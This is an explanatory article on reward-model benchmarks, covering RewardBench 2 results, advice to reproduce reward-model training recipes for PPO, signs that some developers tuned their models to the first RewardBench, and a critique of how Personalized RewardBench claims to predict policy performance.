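Malik and colleagues advise teams that use PPO to "take the recipe" of the top reward model instead of downloading it. These teams would train a new reward model with the same data and settings, starting from a model related to their own policy.

In their results, two reward models used both sets of pairs, the same learning rate and one pass through the data. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.6 on RewardBench 2 and raised the policy to 54.5. The one built on Tülu 3 8B SFT scored 68.0 and raised it to 60.4. A team that chose the second model would give up 4.6 points on the leaderboard and gain 5.9 points in the policy's score.

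The team trained 120 reward models. Combining the Skywork and Tülu pairs gave a higher average than either set alone for every starting model tested with all three options. Skywork's pairs helped most with Focus and Safety, and Tülu's with Factuality. Most developers train reward models for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best combinations used two. With the same pairs, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8, while one built on the base model without chat training averaged 64.9.

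Teams can follow this advice only if the recipe is public, and they could not reproduce the V2 model that leads the ranking without Skywork's unreleased data. Downloading a finished model is more defensible for best-of-N sampling. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert recommends using RewardBench 2 to select a model for one's own domain for best-of-N sampling or data filtering.

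### Signs of tuning to the first RewardBench

Malik and colleagues also compared reward models' scores on the old and new benchmarks. The scores agreed closely for models they had trained themselves, and less closely for other developers' models. They suggest that those developers may have tuned their models to the old benchmark.

For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5 on RewardBench, and an Ai2 reward model built on the same Llama checkpoint scored 88.9. On RewardBench 2 they scored 73.1 and 72.6, so Skywork's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 0.5.

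This fits the other evidence of tuning in Skywork's case, but agreement between benchmarks can also weaken without tuning. Ai2's models came from one training program and two sets of pairs, while outside developers used many kinds of data and methods. Models that differ in more ways will also differ more in which benchmark they do better on.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from people whose earlier posts and stated needs are known. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question, one that meets the person's needs and one that deliberately ignores them. Human raters scored both kinds of answer highly for accuracy and general helpfulness. The best judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas. When it also received the list of the person's needs, it was right at least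 97% of the time, so the low scores don't come from ambiguous labels.

Its rank correlations with practical results were low in a comparison of six reward models, at 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Each model picked the best of 16 answers from a Qwen2.5 policy with half a billion parameters and supplied the reward for training that policy with PPO.

The paper nevertheless calls its benchmark a faithful predictor of policy performance. It bases this claim partly on another measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, on which the benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO. This measure gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. With six models, putting the right one first earns about two-thirds of a perfect score. InternLM2-7B ranked first on the pairs, at best-of-16 and with PPO. But InternLM2-1.8B ranked last on the pairs and second in both uses, so a developer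 relying on the pairs would probably have eliminated it.

Six models are too few to establish whether the true correlation is low or high. Leaving out InternLM2-1.8B raises the best-of-16 correlation from 0.26 to 0.7. The PPO results are also unstable, perhaps because the team used no KL penalty. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B scored below 0.01 in two of the three subject areas, compared with at least 0.12 before training.

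The best-of-16 ranking in this experiment nearly matched the PPO ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A best-of-N trial with the actual policy would therefore have predicted the PPO results much better than the benchmark did. In the experiment with Tülu, however, such a trial would have led to choosing the wrong reward models.
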